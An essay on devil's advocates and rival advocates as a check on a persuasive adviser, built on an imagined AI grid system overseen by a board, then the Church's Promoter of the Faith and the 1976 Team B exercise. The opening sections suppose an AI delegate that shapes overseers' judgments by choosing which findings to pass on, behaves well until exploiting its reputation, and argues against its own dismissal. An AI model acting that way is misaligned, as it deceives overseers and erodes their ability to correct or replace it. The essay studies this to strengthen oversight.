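# Devil's advocates and rival advocates as a check on a dominant persuader

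## Why one persuasive adviser is a problem for those who oversee it

A devil's advocate is a person whose job is to argue against a proposal, whatever he or she believes about it. The name comes from the Catholic Church, where an official with that nickname argued against candidates for sainthood. Other institutions have similar arrangements. Intelligence agencies have brought in rival panels of analysts, armies and companies keep teams that attack their own plans, courts hear opposing lawyers, and some parliaments pay an official opposition. All of them address a problem that arises when decision-makers depend on an adviser who knows more, or argues better, than they do. If nobody answers the adviser, the adviser's view tends to prevail whether or not it is right. Researchers now ask whether AI systems that argue against each other could help the people who supervise AI in the same way.

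Suppose an AI system runs a country's electricity grid. It decides which power stations generate, how much spare capacity to hold and when to take lines out of service for repair. Each year a board of nine people must decide whether to renew its authority. The members are capable, but none of them could run a grid, and nearly everything they know about this one comes from the system: the fault statistics, the demand forecasts, the account of last winter's near miss, and the estimate of what would happen if somebody else took over. The system also argues better than anyone else the board hears. In this year's application, it proposes closing the last control room from which people could run the grid by hand.

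The grid system is a delegate, meaning a person, body or AI system that holds authority from someone else and must answer for its use. The board is the overseer, which judges the delegate and can correct, limit or dismiss it. The system is also a dominant persuader, a source that argues better than anyone else its audience hears, so its view tends to prevail whether or not it is right. The problem arises when one party is both, unlike a delegate who argues poorly or a gifted lobbyist who holds no authority. A rival advocate is anyone, whether a devil's advocate or a sincere opponent, who has the task of arguing against the dominant persuader before the same decider.

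The board is imaginary, but AI companies are arguing about how many decisions to hand over to AI. In November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were resisting a view common inside Anthropic, that people should cede some decisions to superintelligent AI (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* endorsed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

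### What the power to dismiss is worth

The board formally has much more power than the system, since it can veto any proposal and end the system's authority altogether. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why such powers can give their holder little control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their directors, that top executives may dominate those directors, and that the executives often rubber-stamp the projects their own divisions send up.

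Their model has a principal and a subordinate, who can carry out one project or none. The candidate projects all look alike at first and some would do real harm, so a principal who knows nothing does better to do nothing than to pick one at random. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α is a number above 0 and no greater than 1 that measures how well their interests agree. Both then investigate. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the subordinate has probability e. A higher probability takes more effort. The subordinate chooses which findings to pass on, and the principal decides.

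A principal who has learned the facts takes her own favourite and can ignore the subordinate. A principal who has learned nothing, but hears a recommendation from a subordinate who has, must choose between that recommendation, worth αB on average, and inaction, worth nothing. So she approves it. Before she subtracts the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the grid board has a one in twenty chance of working out the facts for itself (E = 0.05), the system nearly always knows them (e = 0.95), and α is 0.6. The system's preference then decides the outcome about 90% of the time, and the board gets about 59% of what a fully informed board would get, even though it keeps its veto. Approval is the best choice for a board that knows so little, so this result doesn't require anyone to be lazy or afraid. A stronger veto would change nothing, because it would leave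 E the same.

Aghion and Tirole list conditions that give the subordinate still more real authority, and several apply to the grid board. Overloaded principals have little time to learn about each decision, and when a decision is urgent they have to cut their investigation short. When several superiors share the benefit of stepping in, each has less reason to do so, and requiring them all to agree makes stepping in even harder. Aghion and Tirole also remark that directors who get involved only once the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report.

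*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. It argues that economies and states have served human interests largely because they needed human participation, and that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, explicit controls such as voting can weaken without any coordinated bid for power by the AI systems. The grid case is a small example. Once the control room closes, the board still has the right to dismiss the system but has nobody to replace it.

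Persuasion makes the problem worse than it is in the model. Aghion and Tirole treat α as fixed and the value of inaction as known. The grid board has to estimate both, and it gets its estimates from the delegate. A persuasive delegate can therefore make its aims look closer to the board's than they are, and make dismissal look ruinous. It can do this without making false statements, by choosing which findings to pass on. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts true but misleading claims as persuasion. He also judges that current AI systems already equal or surpass expert debaters on political topics in short laboratory conversations.

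In the model's terms, a rival advocate can raise E without requiring the nine members to become engineers. But the subordinate benefits from its own findings only when the principal has not found out for herself, so the more she checks, the less effort it puts into looking. This is a sensible account of a division manager. Whether an AI system's effort would fall in the same way depends on how its developers trained it, and we cannot determine that from a model of human careers.

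### Why a good record proves less than it seems to

The board may not be able to tell a trustworthy adviser from an untrustworthy one by watching what it does, because an adviser with hostile aims has a reason to behave, for a while, just as a friendly one would. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a party of uncertain motives. In the model, only actions can communicate reliability, so advisers benefit from building a reputation by supplying accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

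Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to estimate the size of the problem. Suppose the board initially thinks it equally likely that the system's aims match its own and that they conflict. If a system with conflicting aims would report accurately every year until the one that mattered, ten accurate years leave the board's confidence that the aims match at 50%. If such a system had a one-in-twenty chance of making a detectable slip each year, ten years without one would raise that confidence to about 63%.

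The board cannot tell from the delegate's conduct at the hearing whether to trust it, either. A delegate that shares the board's aims will argue hard against dismissal if dismissal would endanger the grid, and one with conflicting aims will argue just as hard to keep its control. Both will send clear reports and answer questions promptly. So will a delegate that shares the board's aims but misunderstands the grid, and it may matter little to people who lose power in January whether deceit or honest error was the cause.

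The board can still try to judge the arguments themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can justifiably trust one expert over another while remaining a novice. He separates exoteric statements, which lie outside the specialism and which a novice may be able to check, from esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot establish. The board can find out whether the lights stayed on last winter, but not whether the grid would survive losing two large power stations in the same minute, or whether the evidence in the system's report supports its conclusion. An expert's case consists largely of esoteric claims like these.

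Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge between two experts: the arguments each makes for her own view and against her rival's, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), evidence of their interests and biases, and their track records. With a single delegate, there is less to go on, starting with the lack of an opposing argument to compare with the system's. Outside engineers may agree with the system, but their agreement adds little if they work from its data. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru's slavish followers and the repetition of a rumour. The system's stake in renewal is a reason for caution, but it does not make any particular claim false. Its track record is subject to the problem Sobel describes.

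### Five questions about any rival

A board that needs to hear from the other side could hire a firm of engineers, license a second AI system from a different developer, or tell one of its own members to object. These options offer very different protections, and five questions distinguish them much better than the objector's title does.

1. Who picks the rival? If the company that supplies the grid system chooses the opponent, it can choose a weak one. A board that chooses for itself may prefer an opponent who won't embarrass it.
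2. What may the rival see? With only the system's annual report in hand, a rival can attack the reasoning and must take the data on trust. Access to the raw fault logs would let it find out what the report left out.
3. What does the rival gain, and for what? A rival that earns a bonus each time the board rejects a proposal has reason to attack sound proposals along with bad ones. A flat fee removes that temptation and may also remove the effort. Payment for each confirmed error sounds better than either, but somebody has to do the confirming.
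4. Must the decider hear the rival and answer it? Nothing stops a busy board from filing an objection unread. If the rules require a written reply before the vote, ignoring the rival at least takes some work.
5. Who decides in the end? If it is the same nine people, everything depends on what they can make of a dispute between two parties who both know more than they do. The board could hand the dispute to an expert judge, and would then have to decide whether to trust the judge.

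### Two hypotheses

The first hypothesis is that rivals expose errors the board would miss. Goldman explains why this might work even when the board can't follow the technical points. If one expert in a debate offers a rebuttal to every piece of evidence the other presents, and the other never manages to rebut hers, a novice can see that pattern without being able to tell whether the rebuttals are sound. Goldman thinks it is reasonable to treat the pattern as a sign of superior expertise, though not a conclusive one. A board with only one adviser can't look for this sign, because the adviser has no rival to debate.

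The competing hypothesis is that rivals only add more persuaders. Goldman partly supports this one too, warning that polish can make skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses seem better informed than they are. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a layperson should do when all the experts may be biased or have interests that conflict with the layperson's own, or when nobody can tell which of them do, and suggests that we are often in this situation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that novices have little hope of settling the issue for themselves, and doubts that assessing the experts will reliably lead them to a better justified judgment.

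A little arithmetic shows what would count in favour of each. Take a yes-or-no question on which the delegate's advice is right with probability p, and a board that follows the advice whenever it hears nobody else. That board is right with probability p. Now bring in a rival. Let c be the share of the delegate's bad advice that the rival gets the board to reject, and f the share of its good advice that the rival gets the board to reject. The board is now right with probability

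p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c,

which is an improvement only if (1 − p)c is greater than pf. When the delegate is right nine times in ten, c has to be more than nine times f. A rival that catches half the errors does net harm if it also sinks 6% of the sound proposals.

On the first hypothesis, c, the share of the delegate's errors that the rival corrects, is far larger than f, the share of the delegate's correct recommendations that the rival overturns. On the second, in its pure form, the board sides with whoever argues better regardless of the truth, so c equals f. The rival then leaves the board worse off whenever the delegate is right more than half the time. For example, if the delegate is right 90% of the time and c and f are both 30%, adding the rival lowers the board's accuracy from 90% to 66%. Measuring only how many errors a rival catches cannot show which hypothesis is correct.

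The threshold changes when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If following one bad recommendation does as much harm as rejecting twenty good ones, as might be true when the risk is a national blackout, then even a rival with c equal to f lowers the board's expected losses. But the board would then lose even less by rejecting everything the delegate proposed, which doesn't require a rival.

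## The devil's advocate in the making of saints

The Church's devil's advocate was formally called the Promoter of the Faith, and for more than three centuries he had to put his objections to proposed saints in writing. Popes at first appointed promoters case by case. *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith* (Gray, 2015) shows that the post became permanent in January 1631, when Urban VIII chose Antonio Cerri. Popular accounts date the office to 1587, but *Advocatus Diaboli* (Burtsell, 1907) associates that year with the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that handled candidates for sainthood.

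The Church makes a saint in two stages. Beatification permits people to venerate the candidate in a particular place or religious order, and canonisation, which normally comes later, extends this to the whole Church. A candidate almost always has supporters, because the Church takes up a case (called a cause) only where many people already think the person holy. The candidate is dead, and nobody has an obvious reason to argue against sainthood. The supporters may also be well organised. McCleary and Barro (2022), in *Martyrs and Confessors*, found that at least 80% of the men beatified from 1588 to 1900 for reasons other than martyrdom belonged to religious orders, which had the networks to promote their own members.

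### A cause under the old rules

Suppose a nun died in 1890 and her order asks for her canonisation in 1945, under the 1917 Code of Canon Law. The order appoints a postulator to run the cause. The local bishop appoints judges, a notary and a local promoter of the faith. The postulator submits a list of claims about the nun's virtues and names witnesses to support them. The promoter writes the questions for the witnesses and calls people who knew her well but whom the postulator did not name. The postulator may not attend the hearings. A session is invalid if the promoter is absent and the judges did not summon him.

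The tribunal also collects everything the nun wrote and checks that nobody has been venerating her without permission. The papers then go to Rome, where the petitioners' side submits a short life of the nun, the arguments in her favour and a summary of the evidence. A deputy of the Promoter General, the chief promoter in Rome, compares the summary with the original testimony to make sure it leaves out nothing important. The Promoter General writes his objections, and the petitioners' lawyer, called the advocate, writes a reply. Both go into a dossier, the *positio*, with the evidence. The cardinals of the Congregation vote on what to recommend, and the pope decides whether the cause may go on.

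If the pope lets the cause continue, most of these steps happen again. The Promoter General names two deputies to sit with a second local tribunal, which works under papal authority, and sends it his own questions under seal. Back in Rome, he and the advocate exchange documents about whether this second inquiry followed the rules. They do the same for each of three meetings on the nun's virtues, and once more over her alleged miracles. Including the exchange before the second inquiry, that makes six rounds of written objection and reply. The pope alone makes the final decision.

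The Promoter General was in a strong position to oppose a case. The pope appointed him, so the petitioners could not choose a weak opponent. Rules of 1634 gave him all the material the petitioners submitted, and he could add to it through his own questions and witnesses. Rules of 1642 required him to put his objections in writing. He had no part in the judgment. But only the advocate, not the cardinals or the pope, had to answer him.

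The Promoter's incentives are harder to describe. Promoters swore, on pain of excommunication, to do their work faithfully and accept no gifts, and they were not supposed to want to win. Noval, a commentator on the 1917 Code whom Gray quotes, wrote that a Promoter should not oppose a candidate "with all his strength" and could admit facts that the evidence plainly established. But Noval also wanted him to raise slight difficulties, because some turn out to be serious. Holding the office evidently did not harm the career of Prospero Lambertini, who was Promoter for about twenty years and later became Pope Benedict XIV.

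Molinari reports in the encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate* that petitioners had to abandon several promising causes because they could not answer the Promoter's objections, but gives no names or numbers. Molinari also thinks the objections improved the successful causes by making petitioners study the candidate more thoroughly. This is plausible, since the advocate for a cause could not simply ignore the objections, but it is an insider's judgment, unsupported by measurement.

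There is better evidence of a delay that a pope imposed. Thousands of priests and other church personnel died in the Spanish Civil War. It was hard to tell whether they had died for their faith or for political reasons, so Paul VI barred their causes until fifty years after the deaths, according to McCleary and Barro. The first beatifications followed in 1987, and by 2021 popes had beatified 2,053 of the dead.

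### From opponent to chairman

Popes had been cutting back the old procedure for some time. Pius XI set up a historical section in 1930 to study older causes from documents, and in 1969 Paul VI merged the two rounds of evidence-gathering into one. In January 1983 John Paul II repealed the rest with *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*. He wrote that bishops had often asked for a simpler process and that experience had shown the need for further revision.

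Under Article 7, officials called relators "study the causes entrusted to them" and prepare the *positio*. Article 13 requires each relator to do this with a collaborator from outside the department and "according to the rules of critical hagiography", the scholarly standards for writing about saints' lives. Article 10 keeps a single Promoter of the Faith, whose first duty is "to preside over the meeting of the theologians, with the right to vote". He also reports on that meeting and attends the later meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote. The article does not require him to object to anything. The reform moved him from arguing, with no power to judge, to chairing one of the bodies that judge. In the dioceses, an official called the promoter of justice replaced the local promoter, and Gray notes that the law no longer explicitly requires either of them to oppose a cause.

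The old system was close to an adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral judge decides. The relator's study is closer to an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge directs the search for evidence. This is an advantage when the evidence lies in archives, because a trained historian may be better at weighing old documents than two canon lawyers at arguing over them. The weakness is that the person looking for problems also writes the file on which everyone else votes. Specialist historians check some of these files and theologians vote on them all, but none of these people has the specific job of finding problems.

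The present Promoter, Alberto Royo Mejía, was a relator until Pope Francis promoted him in January 2023, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Resignations and Appointments (continued)* (2023). In Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024), he says of the old role and the new that "the idea is the same", and compares his work to a prosecutor's. He may well be a tougher critic than Article 10 requires, but the current rules would allow a successor simply to chair the meeting, which the 1917 Code did not.

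Outsiders can still object as witnesses. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had written a hostile book about Mother Teresa, gave evidence against her to a church inquiry in Washington in 2001. John Paul II, who had already waived three years of the waiting period for her cause, beatified her in 2003. A witness is in a much weaker position than the old Promoter, who saw the whole file, wrote questions for other witnesses and received written replies. But Hitchens believed his objections, which a Promoter need not, and psychologists have tested in groups whether sincere belief makes an objector more effective.

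Later changes have not restored the old exchange. The Holy See (2007) issued detailed instructions for diocesan inquiries, and in 2017 Francis added a ground for canonisation, the free offering of one's life. On 21 October 2026 Leo XIV told a Vatican congress that the proof of holiness must rest on testimony that is "authentic, credible and above all suspicion". He asked for rigorous checking of recent causes as well as old ones, according to InfoVaticana's *El Papa pide rigor histórico en las causas de canonización* (2026), but announced no new rules.

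### Did the reform open the gates?

People often claim that the Church began to make far more saints once the devil's advocate stopped arguing, and the numbers did rise steeply. The table leaves out martyrs because popes often honour them in large groups. Of the 849 martyrs Francis had canonised by early 2022, 813 were the Martyrs of Otranto, who died in 1480. Figures up to John Paul II come from *Saints Marching In, 1590-2009* (Barro and McCleary, 2011), and those for Benedict XVI and Francis come from McCleary and Barro's later count, which ends in early 2022. The yearly rates are the counts divided by time in office.

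| Pope | In office | Beatified | Canonised | Beatified per year | Canonised per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo XIII | 1878–1903 | 23 | 11 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Pius X | 1903–1914 | 11 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Benedict XV | 1914–1922 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pius XI | 1922–1939 | 30 | 24 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Pius XII | 1939–1958 | 38 | 30 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| John XXIII | 1958–1963 | 6 | 10 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Paul VI | 1963–1978 | 33 | 16 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
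| John Paul II | 1978–2005 | 319 | 80 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Benedict XVI | 2005–2013 | 95 | 42 | 12.1 | 5.3 |
| Francis | 2013–early 2022 | 78 | 50 | 8.9 | 5.7 |

The largest increase was in beatifications under John Paul II. Canonisations rose later and by less, partly because he left his successors so many beatified people to canonise. Barro and McCleary estimate in religion.info's *Catholic Protestant competition accelerating the numbers of Catholic saints* (2015) that, without that backlog, Benedict XVI would have canonised about 15 people instead of 42.

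Beatifications became more frequent under John Paul II before his reform, so the reform cannot explain that initial rise. He took office in October 1978, more than four years before the reform. Barro and McCleary count 285 beatifications from 1590 to the end of 1982, 259 of them before his election. The other 26 came at a rate of about 6 a year, almost three times Paul VI's rate, while the Promoter still had a duty to object. From 1983 until John Paul II's death the rate was about 13 a year, and the reform may have contributed to this second rise.

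Other rules also changed in 1983. Barro, McCleary and McQuoid (2010), in *Economics of Sainthood*, list three ways in which John Paul II streamlined the process: ending the "litigious" format, requiring one miracle instead of two at each stage, and having bishops and Rome cooperate more closely. The miracle rule probably helped raise the numbers, though it's hard to say by how much. Martyrs offer a rough comparison because, according to Barro and McCleary, they need no miracle for beatification. Their beatifications also rose, from 5 a year up to 1977 to about 40 a year under John Paul II (about 21 without the Spanish Civil War cases), so something besides the miracle rule was contributing to the increase.

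The Church also cut the waiting period before a cause could begin from fifty years after death to five, but this seems to have made little difference to the number of beatifications. Before 1983, 13% of beatifications came within fifty years of the person's death, compared with 16% from 1983 to 2009. Even without the 54 people in that 16%, the Church beatified about 11 people a year in the later period.

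New causes from outside Europe do not explain most of the increase either. Their number did grow, and the three popes from John Paul II to Francis were responsible for 72% of all non-martyr beatifications in Latin America since 1588 (McCleary and Barro 2022, *Martyrs of Latin America, 1854-2022*). But only about 21% of John Paul II's non-martyr beatifications were of people who had lived outside Europe. Without them his rate would have been about 9.5 a year, still more than four times Paul VI's.

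Barro and McCleary favour the remaining explanation, papal policy. They compared 38 popes across six regions, and related each pope's yearly rate of beatification in a region to its existing saints, its unfinished causes (people beatified but not yet canonised) and its Catholic and Protestant populations. John Paul II and Benedict XVI, the last two popes in their data, each beatified 9 or 10 more people a year than this pattern predicted, which Barro and McCleary interpret as "diminished standards". Since about 1900, popes had also beatified more people in a region when its Protestant population was larger, which they read as a response to competition.

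The excess by itself doesn't establish that. The calculation has one term for the whole of John Paul II's reign, so it cannot separate the effect of his wishes from the effect of the rules he changed. The same excess would appear if the Church had become quicker at handling equally good candidates, and there is some reason to think it had. Royo says that causes used to get stuck in "a very tight funnel", because the Promoter alone had to study them all, and that relators have greatly sped things up. If so, the reform could have raised the numbers by adding staff, which the Church could have done by hiring more promoters, without ending the adversarial exchange.

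A count of successful causes also cannot show whether the Promoter improved the Church's decisions. It leaves out the candidates he stopped, and there is no independent record of which of them deserved to succeed.

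## Team B: a rival panel given the same secret evidence

In 1976 the United States government gave outside critics the secret evidence behind its main assessment of Soviet nuclear forces and asked them to write a competing one. The official analysts became known as Team A and the critics as Team B. Their disagreements are easier to check than the Church's judgments about saints, because some were about bombers and missiles, which people could later count.

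The assessment was a National Intelligence Estimate, one of a yearly series on Soviet forces for intercontinental war. Analysts from the CIA, the State Department and the armed services worked on it together. The Director of Central Intelligence, who also headed the CIA, issued it to the president and other senior officials. According to *Breaking the ONE* (Pulcini, 2022), a history of how the agencies produced these estimates, the drafters had long preferred a single agreed text, with any remaining dissent in footnotes.

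The estimates had a poor record. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, describes two large errors in opposite directions. In December 1957 the analysts expected up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but there were four. In 1964 they expected 400 to 700 by mid-1970, but there were 1,371. The State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis* records that in May 1976 the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending, though not of Soviet weapons.

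The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed the estimates were still too low. Its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford in August 1975, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). William Colby, then the director, suggested that the board first examine the estimate already in preparation. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. By then George H. W. Bush had replaced Colby, and he agreed. He wrote "let her fly!! OK" on a note from an aide who had asked whether he could send the board a draft of the ground rules.

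In 1966 a State Department official had already suggested a similar group of "wise men", and Pulcini reports that a White House staff member dismissed it as "another Gaither panel". The Gaither panel had greatly overestimated Soviet nuclear forces in 1957.

### Twelve rules and three panels

Cherne's *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out twelve ground rules. Bush would choose three questions in consultation with the president's national security adviser, then pick a B Team for each in consultation with a committee of the board. The members had to be experts who were not working on the estimate, and they would see all the information the government had on their question. The two sides would finish their drafts at the same time, exchange them and meet to defend them, without seeking a compromise. Each side could then revise its draft and would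 comment in writing on the other's. The heads of the intelligence agencies would discuss the whole package, and Bush would issue the official estimate as usual. Selected readers would also receive the B Teams' papers, with both sides' comments.

These rules gave the rivals as much access as the official analysts had and guaranteed them a written answer, but offered no reward for being right. They also gave the board that had complained about the estimates a say in choosing the rivals, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the board's members took an active part in the selection.

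Two of the panels dealt with technical questions, one with the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other with how well Soviet air defences could stop low-flying aircraft. The committee judged these panels' discussions with the official analysts the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give-and-take, but it did not try to decide whose figures were right. Minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) show how much guesswork remained. A member of the accuracy panel said his group thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate implied. He also said that no data existed on the guidance systems of the two newest large missiles.

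The third panel, which is the one people usually mean by "Team B", dealt with Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its members and advisers included retired generals, former diplomats and Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) says the members were "deliberately selected" from analysts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Their task was to find out whether the evidence would support a good case for that view. They had twelve weeks at most, which they said was too little.

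At their first meeting, on 18 August, Team B's members agreed to produce a "lawyer's brief". They had to make the strongest case for one answer, whereas the official analysts had to give their best judgment of what the Soviet Union was doing. Unlike a traditional devil's advocate, Team B's members believed the case they were making.

### The charge of mirror-imaging

Team B argued mainly that the official analysts read American assumptions into Soviet behaviour, a mistake it called mirror-imaging. The analysts relied mainly on "hard" data, such as satellite photographs and intercepted signals, and paid less attention to "soft" data, such as Soviet military writings. But a photograph of a missile silo does not show what its owners want it for. According to Team B, the analysts filled this gap with ideas common in Washington.

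The most important of these was mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that each side deters the other by being able to devastate it even after a surprise attack. Once a country has enough surviving weapons to do that, more of them add little. If Soviet leaders thought the same way, they would be expected to stop building at some point, and their bomb shelters were just a precaution. Team B argued that Soviet leaders instead wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war, and saw this ability as part of deterrence rather than an alternative to it. Shelters, air defences and accurate missiles would then all belong to one plan. Team B complained that the official analysts missed the plan because they assessed each weapon separately and dismissed each as unimportant.

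In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) later blamed the influence of American scientists. He thought they had assumed that nuclear weapons had only one rational use, whoever owned them, and had ignored Soviet publications that described another.

A draft internal CIA review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), re-examined the estimates since 1960. It criticised Team B's alternative account of Soviet aims as "asserted, not documented", and rejected its suggestion that the analysts had played down the threat to suit government policy. But it upheld the charge of mirror-imaging in several cases. The analysts of the 1960s had assumed that Soviet leaders would be content with rough equality in missiles, and the reviewers thought that a closer reading of Soviet military writings would have corrected them. In other cases, including anti-submarine warfare, the reviewers found that the analysts had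 considered the differences between Soviet and American practice and reached a different conclusion. The review's support for the mirror-imaging charge is strong evidence for that part of Team B's case, because it comes from the side that Team B had attacked.

Garthoff, one of Team B's harshest critics, agrees that the analysts misjudged Soviet aims in the 1960s, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it had built more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles to do so. Garthoff thinks the analysts should therefore have expected the Soviet Union to want a large force too. If he is right, their mistake was to judge Soviet leaders by American theory rather than American practice.

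### The meetings, the estimate and the leaks

The two sides met formally three times after exchanging drafts. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found little give-and-take on the broad question of Soviet aims. It also criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to argue against "prestigious and articulate" opponents. The board had set up the exercise because it thought the official view needed a challenge, but the challengers were more persuasive in these meetings.

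Team B changed the official estimate less than early reports suggested. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees". Garthoff thinks that Team B encouraged like-minded officers in Air Force intelligence and made some of the CIA's statements about Soviet aims more cautious, but changed little else. Later estimates of particular weapons moved closer to Team B's, which he attributes to new evidence. For example, the analysts raised their estimates of missile accuracy after Soviet tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than expected.

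A clearer change came in January 1977, in a separate estimate of Soviet strategic objectives. It set out one argument that Soviet leaders thought decisive military superiority was attainable and were working towards it, and another that they took advantages where they could but did not realistically expect to be able to win a nuclear war. The agencies did not have to say which they accepted. Bush, in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence*, explained that this was meant to help readers understand the debate "rather than to resolve it". The estimate also listed points on which all the agencies agreed, including one close to Team B's main claim, that the Soviet Union had never accepted mutual assured destruction.

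It's hard to say how much of this Team B caused, because the armed services had been making similar arguments in their dissents since 1974. *Intelligence Report of Team B*, an introduction to the document by the NIPP, an American defence institute, gives Team B more credit. It says the report changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, but does not compare the estimates before and after.

The exercise was supposed to stay secret. On 2 December 1976, according to the CIA minutes, Team B discussed how to reach a wider audience. Pipes had asked about declassifying the report, and an official had refused. The members considered publishing articles that left out the secret material, and Paul Wolfowitz, an adviser, worried that selective leaks would discredit their work. On 26 December the New York Times published an account of the team's conclusions. The Senate committee could not establish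 who was responsible for the leaks, but it found that they had given the public a garbled and one-sided picture.

### The Senate's findings and three dissenting senators

The committee accepted that outsiders should review the estimates, and thought that Team B had made some valid criticisms, mostly technical ones. It also faulted the official analysts for discussing Soviet aims too briefly to be useful. Its main complaint was that the members chosen for the panel on objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", so the panel's outcome was "predetermined". It also thought the panel had spent much of its time criticising old estimates when it should have been writing an alternative to parts of the new one. The committee recommended that outside reviews continue, with groups that represented a broad range of views.

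Three senators added separate statements. Gary Hart, a Democrat from Colorado, went further than the committee and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the official process already let any agency object to all or part of the text, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department did. He thought a panel with a mandate to argue for one position had discouraged more balanced assessments.

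Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democrat from New York, thought it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with the earlier estimates, because the panel was meant to find out why those estimates had gone wrong. A 1962 inquiry into the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead of a few years before, would sensibly have chosen people who had doubted it. Moynihan added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased. He proposed instead to judge each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained events.

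Malcolm Wallop, a Republican from Wyoming, objected that the committee could not assess the quality of two competing arguments while refusing to say which was right. He wrote that the estimates had failed to reflect Soviet programmes for ten years in a row, and that dissenting views had appeared mostly in footnotes during that time. He also denied that Pipes had reached conclusions about Soviet intentions before looking at the data.

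The minutes are some evidence against Wallop here. At the first meeting, before the staff had ordered the team's library of documents, the members agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, including that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. They were experienced and may have had good reasons for thinking so, but they had not yet examined the full evidence together.

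### What the forecasts were worth

Moynihan's standard is good, and it has become easier to apply with time. The forecasts and outcomes below come from Garthoff, who took much of the official record from a critical review the CIA did in 1989.

| Who made the forecast | Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official analysts, 1964 | Soviet intercontinental missiles in mid-1970 | 400–700 | 1,371 |
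| Official analysts, 1972 | Arrival of a new Soviet heavy bomber | 1978 | 1988, in very small numbers |
| Official analysts, 1975 | Share of old heavy bombers replaced by 1985 | 94% | About 15% |
| Official analysts, 1976 to early 1980s | Yearly growth in Soviet military spending | 4–5% | About 2% |
| Team B, 1976 | Backfire medium bombers by 1984 | 500 | 235 |
| Team B, 1976 | A mobile defence against ballistic missiles | In service | Never in service |

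The official analysts were nearer the truth on two points where the teams disagreed directly. Team B criticised the official draft for expecting the SS-16, a mobile intercontinental missile, to remain a small programme, but the Soviet Union deployed none. Team B also rejected the suggestion that economic difficulties might slow the Soviet build-up, but CIA analysts found in 1982 that growth in Soviet spending on weapons had been close to zero since 1976. Garthoff judges that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the estimate proved wrong, and that its corrections on specific points always made the threat look larger.

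Defenders reasonably reply that Team B was writing about what Soviet leaders wanted. Team B said in its report that it would not try to assess their chances of success, so their failure to gain superiority doesn't prove that they never sought it. Garthoff concedes that nobody can fully settle the question of intentions, but he knows of no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could survive and win a nuclear war, and some evidence suggests they did not. In 1981, during the period from 1980 to 1983 when Team B had thought the threat might peak, Soviet intelligence began an unusually intense watch for a surprise American attack, which a government confident of its superiority would be unlikely to do.

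Moynihan relied on weaker evidence, noting that by 1978 Team B's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. This shows that the view was persuasive, but the spending figures that made it respectable were too high.

### A rival that could correct only one kind of error

From 1974 to 1986, every yearly estimate overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. The board had chosen a panel suited to correcting the mistakes of the 1960s, when the analysts had expected too few missiles. By 1976 the analysts were making the opposite mistake, and a panel that thought the estimates too mild was unlikely to notice. Nobody could have been sure of this at the time, but at a joint meeting of the B Teams, one participant, whose name the CIA removed from the minutes, remarked that underestimates tended to follow overestimates in cycles. Garthoff thinks the government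 needed a more imaginative "Team C".

The selection also made Team B's conclusion less informative. If a panel would probably call the threat understated whether or not it was, its saying so should hardly change anyone's mind. Such a panel's arguments can still be valuable, as Moynihan said. The charge of mirror-imaging was useful because reviewers could check it against old estimates. Nobody could check the forecasts for years, so readers in 1976 had to judge them partly by the forecasters' reputations.

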